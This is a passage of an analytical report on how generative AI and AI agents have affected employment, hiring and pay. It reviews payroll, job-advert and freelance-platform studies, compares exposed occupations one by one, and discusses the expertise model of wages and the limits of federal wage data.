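Differences between firms also matter. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm, young workers' employment was only about 7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been in the most exposed fifth of jobs, and 11 percent lower in the next fifth. The estimate for the most exposed fifth also depends heavily on the sample rules and data. It was 11 percent in the 2025 version, but applying that version's sample rules to the updated data reduces it to 5 percent, which is not statistically significant. Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*,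 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this raises "legitimate questions" about the cause and size of the national effect.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government records linking employers to their workers to track employment across combinations of industry and state, ranked by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was the main cause. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

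These records make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of ADP's clients. However, they identify industries rather than occupations, so they can't show whether a bank hired fewer analysts or fewer cleaners. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Census Bureau's survey found few businesses using AI even ten months later. Such a quick drop more likely reflects employers' expectations, or something other than AI, than work AI had already taken over. Tucker also found some evidence that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

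### AI agents and job adverts

AI agents spread later than chatbots, so a test based on them depends less on what happened in 2022. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) combines data on agent use with 34.8 million job adverts from 1,784 publicly listed US companies.

Their data on AI use come from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They counted a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling a software tool, for example to run code or read a file. They then measured each company's exposure from its share price:

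weekly share return = a + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return + error

Here γ measures how the share moves with the whole stock market. The researchers call β the company's agentic beta. It is high if the company's shares tend to do better in weeks when agent use grows quickly than the market's movement alone would predict. They recalculated β every month from the previous 26 weeks of data.

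A company with a β one standard deviation above average had 2.1 percent lower growth in job adverts over the next six months, and 3.2 percent lower over nine. These comparisons adjust for industry and for company characteristics such as size and profitability.

The study also covers the release of Claude Code 2.0, an update to Anthropic's programming agent, on 29 September 2025, with each company's β fixed just before the release. Until then, job adverts had not differed significantly between companies with high and low β. Over the following six months, adverts grew 4.7 percent less for each additional standard deviation of β, or about 4.2 percent less after allowing for exposure to AI in general. For the average company in the sample, the smaller figure means about 82 fewer adverts out of 2,006.

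Adverts for senior jobs hardly changed, but growth in adverts for other jobs was 4.5 percent lower. Borri and colleagues also found a decline when they compared adverts for the same occupation at different companies, so differences in which occupations companies recruit for don't fully explain the decline. Occupational exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, added little to the prediction.

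This design compares companies more directly than the payroll study does, but it doesn't show whether any of them used agents. A β from 26 weekly returns is a rough estimate, and it reflects how investors value a company. As a check, the researchers found that high-β companies were more likely to mention AI agents in their annual and quarterly reports over the next six months, by a modest 1.4 percentage points on an average of 5.5 percent.

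Growth in adverts also weakened at high-β companies before most of the rise in agent use. Agents' share of AI use on OpenRouter rose only from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 11.8 percent in November, before jumping to 21.5 percent in December. Over October and November, growth in adverts was already 3.8 percent lower per standard deviation of β. Companies may have cut recruitment because they expected agents to improve, or something else may have affected the same companies that autumn. Attributing this difference to the release requires assuming that, without it, adverts at high-β and low-β companies would have continued to grow at similar rates. Their similar trends before the release support this assumption but can't prove it.

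Fewer job adverts may not mean fewer jobs, because Borri and colleagues leave out private companies, which might have hired the people that listed companies didn't. Their results also differ from other research on who is affected. Frank and colleagues cite work by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which adverts for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, starting before ChatGPT. Both results could be correct, since the New York Fed compares occupations and Borri and colleagues compare companies, but together they make it less certain that AI reduces demand for junior staff first.

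### Young workers in Europe and Canada

France shows a similar pattern, which makes a purely American explanation less likely because France had different interest rates, tax laws and pandemic policies. *Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the French central bank in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

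Fewer permanent contracts are also ending in France. When existing staff stay longer, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can fall without job losses. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that report intensive AI use and other firms. As in the United States, the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do remotely tend to be easier to automate.

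Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes an age divide in Sweden similar to the one in US payroll data, with employment prospects in AI-related fields falling for young people while employment of older workers rises. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy, but think AI is influencing who gets the remaining jobs.

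Norway is the most important counterexample. In 2025, 35 percent of its workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15 percent. If AI use alone reduced opportunities for young workers, the effect should have appeared there early. Researchers compared young people in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI became widely available. They used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). However, much of Norway's AI use may complement workers' labor rather than replace it, and Norway's small population means fewer young workers in each occupation, which makes modest effects harder to detect.

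Statistics Canada also found little evidence that AI explains a decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). This finding does not rule out an effect in some occupations.

These studies don't allow a direct comparison of the United States and Europe. The French researchers counted permanent contracts, the Swedish researchers studied employment and job adverts, and the US payroll study counted full-time workers at a fixed set of firms. A difference between two countries' results could therefore come from the method. A fair comparison would apply the same exposure scores, age groups and statistical model to similar firms in both places.

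European figures show no general collapse in opportunities for people starting their careers. ECB (2026) calculates that the unemployment rate among 25- to 29-year-olds in the euro area was 8.9 percent in early 2023 and 9.0 percent in early 2026, and that their employment growth has recently picked up. However, employment of young workers as a whole has begun to shrink. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, considers it too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms' adoption is still modest and the data cover too short a period.

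## Occupations affected so far, compared one by one

US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report they summarise, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that there would be 1.5 million more white-collar jobs if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring as possible causes.

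To identify AI's effect on each occupation, we need to ask what AI does in the work now, how employment or demand has changed, what else could explain the change, and which tasks still need a person.

The most detailed US figures come from a BLS survey of about 1.1 million workplaces, whose 2025 results came out in May 2026. Levanon used them to compare each occupation with the average job, after adjusting for growth in the industries that employ it:

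| Occupation | Growth per year, 2015–2019 | Growth per year, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Office supervisors | +1.2% | −2.4% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6% | +1.6% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |

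These figures are relative to the average job, so −4 percent means that an occupation grew four points more slowly than average. The number of jobs in it may have fallen by less than 4 percent. The first row includes the customer service representatives in the second. The later period combines three years of surveys, with little data from 2025 and none from 2026. The survey excludes self-employed people.

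### Software developers and programmers

AI agents now write, test and repair code, but the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code. Official statistics separate computer programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, from software developers, who design the software. Between 2023 and 2025, employment of programmers, web developers and software testers fell by Levanon's measure, while employment of software developers grew by about 2 percent a year and that of data scientists by about 17 percent.

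This is the pattern to expect if AI takes over writing code to a specification. But companies have also long sent such work abroad, and part of the fall in programmer numbers comes from employers reclassifying programmers as developers. Adjusting for industry only partly removes the effect of the 2022 and 2023 technology layoffs.

SIEPR's chart of payroll records from 2021 to 2026 shows that employment of the youngest developers fell markedly after November 2022, while employment of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew. In the first version of the payroll study, which ended in July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. The occupation as a whole can still grow, because people that young hold only a small share of its jobs.

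AI is a more likely cause of the later part of this decline than of the earlier part. SIEPR notes that after the payroll researchers adjusted for other causes, the fall in entry-level employment across exposed occupations became notable only in 2024, when models were much better and more firms used them.

Demand for developers has also picked up. Online job adverts for them grew faster than adverts for other occupations over the year to July 2026, according to research by the job site Indeed, cited by SIEPR. There may still be fewer adverts than before the slump, and the figure doesn't show how many of the jobs are open to beginners. Employers still need people to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility when it fails.

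### Customer service representatives

In call centres, AI answers routine questions directly and suggests replies to human agents. SIEPR describes a study in which an AI assistant raised productivity at a large call centre by 15 percent. Novices and less-skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour. The most skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

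In the payroll data, employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since late 2022, while that of older ones has been stable or has grown. One might instead expect firms to hire more beginners if AI helps them most. A possible explanation for the decline is that the study covered AI that helps agents, while chatbots take over the simple enquiries on which beginners used to learn.

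The BLS survey shows a wider decline. About 2.9 million people work in this occupation, so a relative fall of 4.2 percent means roughly 120,000 fewer jobs each year than if employment had grown at the average rate. That is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, which show stable employment among older staff. However, the payroll data follow full-time workers at a fixed set of surviving firms, so they would miss a call centre that closed or lost its work to a contractor abroad.

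A reader of Levanon's newsletter suggested that the decline would have happened anyway, because companies hired too many service and office staff between 2020 and 2022. Levanon's adjustment can't rule this out, because overhiring could have affected particular occupations as well as whole industries. The sharp reversal in customer service fits both explanations.

Announcements by employers are weaker evidence. Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Take Your Job?* reports that the chief executive of Klarna, a payments company, credited AI with a 40 percent cut in staff. A year later he admitted that Klarna had hired many people back because AI could not do everything the company had expected. Complaints that fall outside the rules still tend to need a person, as do callers who are distressed or need someone with the authority to make an exception.

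### Clerical and sales workers

Clerical work declined more than any other major occupational group in Levanon's data. It fell 5.0 percent before the industry adjustment and 4.8 percent after it, so clerical jobs were not disappearing just because they were in shrinking industries. The declining occupations include bookkeepers and receptionists. Accounting software now reconciles records that bookkeepers used to check by hand, and Levanon suggests that supervisors' jobs are declining because there are fewer clerks to supervise.

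Levanon explains the pattern by how far employers can reduce a job to a process they can specify and verify. Almost all of a records clerk's work can be reduced this way, whereas a manager also has to persuade people and answer for decisions. Two large groups complicate this account. Employment of general office clerks, who number 2.5 million, barely changed, and employment of secretaries went from relative decline to growth. Levanon suggests that earlier automation had already removed the secretaries' routine tasks, but concedes that this explanation came after the result. The same theory could also have explained a decline in secretaries' jobs.

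It is also unclear how much of the clerical decline is due to AI. Several of these occupations began to shrink before generative AI arrived, and an ordinary web form can replace a phone call to a receptionist. Levanon therefore attributes the decline to technology in general, with AI probably speeding it up.

That caution applies even more to sales. The United States has about 1.6 million wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, and their number has fallen modestly. Levanon attributes this to business customers ordering through online portals and marketplaces, which can replace a salesperson's visit without AI. Salespeople are still useful for negotiating unusual orders and keeping large customers. Telemarketers' employment fell by around 14 percent a year, but Levanon considers that estimate too uncertain to rely on.

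Employment growth for human resources specialists slowed from 6.6 to 1.6 percent a year. Employers use AI to screen applicants, but growth could have slowed this much without it, because firms that hire fewer people also need fewer recruiters.

### Freelance writers, translators and designers

A client who decides to use AI can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone, so demand on freelance platforms can change within weeks.

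The first studies found large declines in demand for some freelance work. After the release of ChatGPT, job postings fell by 30 percent for writing and 21 percent for software and web development, compared with postings for more manual work. After the release of image generators, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent (The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*). Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for writing and translation skills fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

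Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in exposed occupations had 2 percent fewer contracts. This is much smaller than the 30 percent drop in postings, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a freelancer can make up for fewer postings by applying more widely, and many postings never lead to a contract.

More recent counts suggest demand is still falling. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), the data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories. They fell by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. Upwork's managers have said that AI is reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less.

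In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3 percent and all postings by 19.1 percent. Entry-level postings therefore fell by about 13 percent relative to all postings (0.707 ÷ 0.809 = 0.87). The wider fall may have causes other than AI. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork now gets fewer new clients through Google because of changes to its search, though Upwork also expects AI to automate more work and cut its 2026 revenue forecast partly for that reason.

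In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint report on the platform. It describes demand moving between services, and clients asking for new combinations of skills. Its figures on AI-related projects, as given in MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), run to April 2026 and compare postings of the same type and month:

| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
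|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price projects | about 52% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | about 41% higher |
| Advertised hourly rate | 1.5% higher |

The larger budgets probably reflect bigger projects more than better pay. A job with 41 percent more hours at a 1.5 percent higher rate would cost a client 43 percent more, which would account for most of the 52 percent difference in budgets. This comparison is rough because the budgets and the hours come from different contracts. The figures can't show whether AI-related projects replace the work that writers and translators have lost, and both companies have a commercial interest in the growth of such projects.

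*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), an independent study, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. The researchers trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win based on their profile and hourly rate, then measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, education, experience, reputation and similar signals became less important in exposed fields, with a drop of 7.8 percent in the most exposed categories relative to a category with no exposure. The importance of price rose by 1.1 percent, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

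Siddiq and Zhang attribute the effect to clients paying less attention to who does the work, because they expect AI to make different people's work more alike. The effect was largest at the end of the period. It may be larger than they estimate, because they took the profiles from the site in March 2026 and missed anyone who had already closed an account.

Levanon considers graphic designers and translators the clearest cases of generative AI reducing employment, because AI tools do the central tasks of both jobs and no other shock hit these occupations at the same time. The BLS survey counts a designer who leaves a company to freelance as a lost job. But demand on freelance platforms has also weakened, so a move to freelancing is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

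AI has also created some work for freelancers. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report that more listings seek people to repair AI's output. Freelancers complain that clients offer too little for this work, and an 87 percent rise could still mean few jobs. People remain hardest to replace where a mistake could have serious consequences, as in a medical translation, or where the client doesn't yet know what to ask for.

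### Why hospitals still want radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because AI would soon do better. Yet US diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress.

One reason is that radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and carry out procedures. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which reading images took up only 36 percent of their time. If AI halved the reading time, radiologists would save 18 percent of their week, and hospitals would need the same number of them if demand for their work rose by 22 percent (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). An ageing population needs more scans, and faster reading may encourage doctors to order more.

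Much of the software also detects only one kind of problem, such as bleeding in the brain, while a radiologist has to notice anything important in the image. A more general model could remove that limit, but someone would still have to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

An ageing population and a shortage of specialists could hide some displacement, because hospitals might have wanted even more radiologists without AI. The training figures predate 2026's AI models. Levanon's comparison leaves out most healthcare occupations because they are concentrated in too few industries. Record recruitment in 2025 is good evidence that Hinton's forecast was wrong about timing, but it is weaker evidence about the next ten years.

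### Junior hiring in law and accounting

AI drafts contracts, summarises evidence and prepares financial analyses. SIEPR cites a study in which an AI tool helped young lawyers do such work faster. Yet employment of lawyers, relative to the average job, grew faster in 2023–2025 than before the pandemic. In accounting, the clear decline is among bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions, rather than among the accountants who interpret and certify the results.

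The total number of lawyers can grow even while junior hiring falls. The closest 2026 figures on junior hiring cover all industries with widespread AI use. Irwin and Brown report that in those industries, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed across the wider economy.

That is a modest fall. If 20 percent of an industry's adverts are normally for beginners, an 8 percent fall would reduce that share to 18.4 percent. The range also isn't an estimate for law or accounting alone. Professional firms may have cut recruitment because clients bought less advice when interest rates rose, or because the firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

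Junior staff are more exposed than their seniors because they do more of the drafting and checking. A partner can ask AI for a first draft and still take responsibility for the advice, as the partner did when a trainee wrote it. Trainees learn to judge contracts partly by drafting many of them, so firms that stop training beginners may later be short of people who can tell when AI's work is wrong.

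### What driverless taxis have done to drivers

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US and Chinese cities. They do all of a taxi driver's main task, so each trip they take could replace one by a human driver. Uber has warned that they could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026). Uber's warning is a forecast and doesn't measure any work lost so far.

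The BLS survey would be slow to detect an effect on drivers' employment. Employment in transport as a whole was just below zero on Levanon's relative measure, but that group includes many jobs besides driving, and most people who drive for Uber are self-employed. Driverless taxis also operate in only some cities, so a national average would hide a large local effect.

Drivers on such platforms are also likely to lose trips before they lose the job. If driverless taxis took 20 percent of the trips in a city, while lower fares raised the total number of trips by 10 percent, human drivers would have 12 percent less work (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), even if all of them stayed on the platform. Work per driver could fall by the same amount without driverless taxis if people who had lost other jobs started driving. The Irish Times describes platform work as a safety net for people who have fallen out of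 the formal labour market, so weak hiring in offices could increase competition among drivers.

Researchers would need to compare drivers' trips and waiting times in cities with and without driverless taxis to separate these causes. Some passengers still need a person to help with luggage or a wheelchair, and someone has to clean the cars and deal with breakdowns. A company can share these workers among many cars, so the jobs created by this work would probably replace only some of the driving jobs.

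### Skilled trades and care work

AI can prepare an electrician's estimates or a care worker's notes, but their main work is physical. OpenAI acknowledges that AI cannot currently install wiring, repair a pipe or replace a roof. A Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant, described in Communications of the ACM, found that roofers and nursing assistants were among the least affected workers. Chatbot records would be expected to show little effect on physical work, and they don't show what robots can do.

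Robots work best where the surroundings and the task change little. The toolmaker Hilti sells one that drills holes in ceilings by following a digital building plan, and some hospitals use wheeled robots to carry medicines and linen. Rewiring an old house is harder to automate, because the electrician has to find hidden cables, work in cramped spaces and change the plan after opening a wall. A care worker helping someone out of bed has to respond to pain, fear or a sudden loss of balance, and a mistake could seriously injure the person.

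Automated packaging lines have replaced some hand packers, whose employment fell even after Levanon's industry adjustment. Employment of forklift operators, stockers and hand labourers held roughly steady on the same measure. Levanon thinks growth in warehousing offset any automation there.

Technology can also remove the need for a trade without doing its tasks. Cashless payment and remote monitoring have reduced work for vending-machine repairers, and cheap electronics and streaming have reduced it for audio and video equipment repairers. Plumbers and electricians are less vulnerable to this because buildings will still need water and power.

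So far there is no comparable evidence that AI has displaced people in the main skilled trades or in personal care. Any change in employment there is more likely to be caused by housebuilding, interest rates and public budgets for care.

### Occupations ranked by the evidence for displacement

The ranking below is a judgement about how well the evidence supports the claim that AI has displaced workers so far. It gives most weight to falls in employment or paid work that several sources confirm, that match what AI can do, and that have few other explanations. For freelancers, the evidence concerns lost work rather than lost jobs.

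| Occupation | Evidence | What AI does now | Measured change | Likeliest other cause | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers and translators | Strong | Writes and translates routine texts | Upwork postings fell 32% (writing) and 20% (translation) in 2025 | Fewer new clients on the platform | Costly or unclear assignments |
| Graphic designers | Fairly strong | Produces images and layouts | Freelance postings fell 17% in early studies; art and design jobs now in relative decline | Move from employment to freelancing | Working out what the client wants |
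| Customer service representatives | Moderate | Answers routine enquiries | Relative decline of 4.2% a year; young staff hit hardest | Pandemic overhiring, offshoring | Disputes and exceptions |
| Bookkeepers and record clerks | Moderate | Enters and reconciles records | From relative growth to decline | Older software | Unusual cases |
| Programmers and junior developers | Mixed | Writes, tests and repairs code | Programmers and young developers down; all developers up about 2% a year | Offshoring, relabelled jobs, technology layoffs | Design, review, responsibility |
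| Wholesale sales representatives | Weak | Handles some routine sales contacts | Modest decline | Online ordering | Negotiation and large accounts |
| Junior lawyers and accountants | Weak | Drafts, summarises and checks | Entry-level share of adverts 3–8% lower across AI-using industries | Weak demand, pandemic overhiring | Judgement and accountability |
| Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | Little so far | Drives in some cities | No measured national loss | More people competing for trips | Helping passengers, breakdowns |
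| Radiologists | None so far | Detects particular findings in images | Record number of US training places in 2025 | Ageing patients may hide an effect | Full diagnosis, procedures, signing reports |
| Skilled trades and care workers | None so far | Helps with paperwork | No decline linked to AI | Construction cycle, care budgets | Nearly all the physical work |

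## What happens to pay

Employers can respond to AI by paying people less or employing fewer of them, so job counts show only part of its effect. Pay and employment have often moved in opposite directions when machines took over some of the work, and Autor and Thompson (2025) explain why in *Expertise*.

### Bookkeepers and stock clerks since 1980

Computers took over much of the routine work in two clerical occupations. Bookkeepers used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand. Stock and inventory clerks checked goods against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. After adjusting pay for inflation, Autor and Thompson estimate these changes in the United States:

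| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeeping lost 31 percent of its jobs while pay rose 39 percent. Stock clerks started out better paid than bookkeepers, but their pay fell 13 percent while their number nearly tripled.

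Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to the tasks that computers did not take over. Bookkeepers still had to solve problems and make decisions that require training, while stock clerks still had to count, weigh and shelve goods, which most people can quickly learn to do.

### How the expertise model works

The model ranks tasks by the expertise they need. A worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. Each worker must do all the tasks in the occupation that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

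Suppose workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An occupation whose hardest task requires expertise of 0.7 is open to 30 percent of workers. If a machine takes over the hard tasks and the hardest one left requires only 0.2, 80 percent of workers can do the job. More people enter, and pay falls. If the machine takes over only the easy tasks, the same 30 percent qualify, but they now spend all their time on work that few others can do. They produce more, and their pay rises.

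In the paper's main version, automation starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. Workers in an occupation therefore gain at first, then lose their advantage once a machine can do their hardest task, so rising pay in an exposed occupation may not last.

It is less obvious why employment should fall when the easy tasks disappear. Autor and Thompson argue that fewer people qualify as the work becomes more demanding, but anyone who could already do the hard tasks can still do them. Some people may be able to handle a hard case once a week but not all day. Or customers may not want enough extra output to keep everyone busy, which Autor and Thompson accept as plausible.

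A test of the model compared official task descriptions for 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared or been added. It rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. Where the required expertise rose, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, and where it fell, the opposite happened. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment. Vocabulary is a rough guide to difficulty, since a hard task such as "comfort a dying patient" can be described in common words.

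Thompson uses taxi driving as an example in an MIT Sloan article. Satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps probably contributed too, by making it easier to start driving for money.

### Claims clerks and IT support

The same test can be applied to occupations exposed to AI. The claims clerk from the earlier example spends 24 of 40 hours on form-checking and letters that AI can do. Suppose AI could also take over 24 hours of an IT support specialist's week, spent diagnosing faults and configuring systems. The difficulty ratings below, from 1 to 5, are invented:

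| Occupation | AI takes over | People keep | Average difficulty before | Average difficulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | Forms and letters, 24 hours (2) | Phone calls, 10 hours (3); disputed claims, 6 hours (5) | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| IT support specialist | Diagnosis and configuration, 24 hours (4) | Guiding users, 10 hours (2); swapping equipment, 6 hours (1) | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Claims clerks and IT support specialists are both 60 percent exposed to AI, but the model predicts that there will be fewer claims clerks, earning more, and more IT support specialists, earning less. The predicted fall in pay is less certain, because AI also makes the remaining workers more productive. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) predict flat or lower pay when an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks and the lost tasks are the expert ones.

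The predictions depend on which tasks AI takes over. If a chatbot handles only password resets, IT support specialists are left with the harder faults and the prediction for them reverses. The predictions also hold only if the remaining tasks stay in one job. An insurer could instead split the claims clerk's job, paying one group less to answer the phone and a smaller group more to settle disputes.

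### Little change in pay records so far

The US payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations but little difference in base pay by exposure. They also checked whether changes in the workforce were hiding an effect on pay. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. Starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure among young new hires, but it rose modestly faster in exposed jobs among older ones. These differences were all small compared with the gap in young workers' employment.

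Other US results show no general fall in pay. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no relation between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

Those studies compare occupations and have no data on which workers use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged AI use, and 4 percent more if it didn't. But these users already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

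After ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent after two years. Earnings did not change even for people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Software developers and marketers, whose pay is relatively flexible, showed no significant effect either, though estimates for single occupations are less precise.

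Comparing users with non-users could miss the effect the expertise model predicts, because if AI made a skill common, pay would fall for everyone who sells it, whether or not they use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also looked at whole occupations and found that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of Denmark's total hours and earnings. This makes a large general fall in pay unlikely. But the data end in December 2024, before AI agents were widespread.

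Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The effect was strongest for moves into IT support and, to some extent, office work, which don't require formal qualifications. There was no effect for moves into teaching and accounting, which require years of study. The model predicts this pattern if AI supplies expertise that people previously needed to enter an occupation. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, though people often change jobs for better pay anyway. Pay in IT support has not measurably fallen, but few people have switched so far.

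### Can federal data support Apollo's 6.7 percent?

Edlich and Slok (2026) reached a very different result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use to identify the highly exposed ones. They report that real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Wage growth was 10.7 percent lower in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent lower among service workers, with no significant effect for top earners.

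The claimed 6.7 percent decline in wage growth seems to mean that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would have been. Apollo estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary. The decline could also mean that growth slowed from 3.0 to 2.8 percent a year, but that would imply a much smaller loss.

The figure for service workers is hard to believe. If their real pay had fallen by almost a quarter relative to other jobs, many would have left for less exposed work at similar skill levels, and employment should have fallen.

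Yearly pay figures for hundreds of US occupations usually come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the BLS survey that Levanon used to compare employment. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) discusses the proper use of these data alongside AI exposure and wage growth. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* discourages using the data to track changes over time. If Apollo's estimate uses OEWS, two features of the survey matter most.

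Each year's figures pool six rounds of answers collected over three years, so the May 2025 figures include pay that employers reported for November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. BLS updates the older answers by assuming that pay in each occupation moved like pay in a broader group. Suppose pay in one occupation fell by 6 percent in summer 2024 while pay in its broader group stayed the same. Only two of the six rounds in the May 2025 figures would reflect the fall, so the published drop would be about 2 percent. Pooling is therefore more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

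**Changes in method.** BLS introduced a new estimation model with the May 2021 figures. Until May 2022, it also sorted most pay into 12 bands and assigned a value to each, but it has since used the exact rates employers report, where available. Each year's figures pool six survey rounds, and the May 2023 figures were the first to use this method for all six. That was also the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The change would cancel out in Apollo's comparison if it affected all occupations equally, but it could look like an effect of AI if it affected low-paid office jobs differently from cleaning or cooking.

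OEWS is therefore unsuitable for comparing one year with the next. Comparing several years before 2022 with several years after is more informative, but the result needs support from a separate source.

### Lower pay offers for new jobs

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides some of that support. It compares jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 10th, in industries such as finance, information and professional services. In OEWS data for 2025, median hourly pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. That figure depends on how the researchers weighted occupations. Without their preferred adjustment, the average effect since 2023 is about a quarter as large.

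Their other source is a large database of career profiles and job adverts. By 2026, the same comparison showed an 8.7 percent fall in advertised pay and a 10.8 percent fall in estimated starting pay. Starting pay fell by 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, with no significant change for senior ones. The overall fall in starting pay is larger than the fall at any one level, so part of it may come from firms creating more low-level positions rather than paying less for the same position.

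These results conflict with the payroll study, in which young people's starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure. Payroll records show what people were paid, while the starting pay in this database is partly a model's estimate. Advertised pay comes directly from the adverts, but several US states began requiring employers to publish pay ranges in 2023, which changed which adverts include pay. Neither difference clearly explains the whole conflict.

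Azar and colleagues also found that fewer people in exposed jobs moved directly to another employer. The yearly rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. When staff have fewer outside offers, a firm has less reason to raise their pay. AI could therefore hold down wages before it eliminates any jobs.

### Why pay may change late, or where few datasets look

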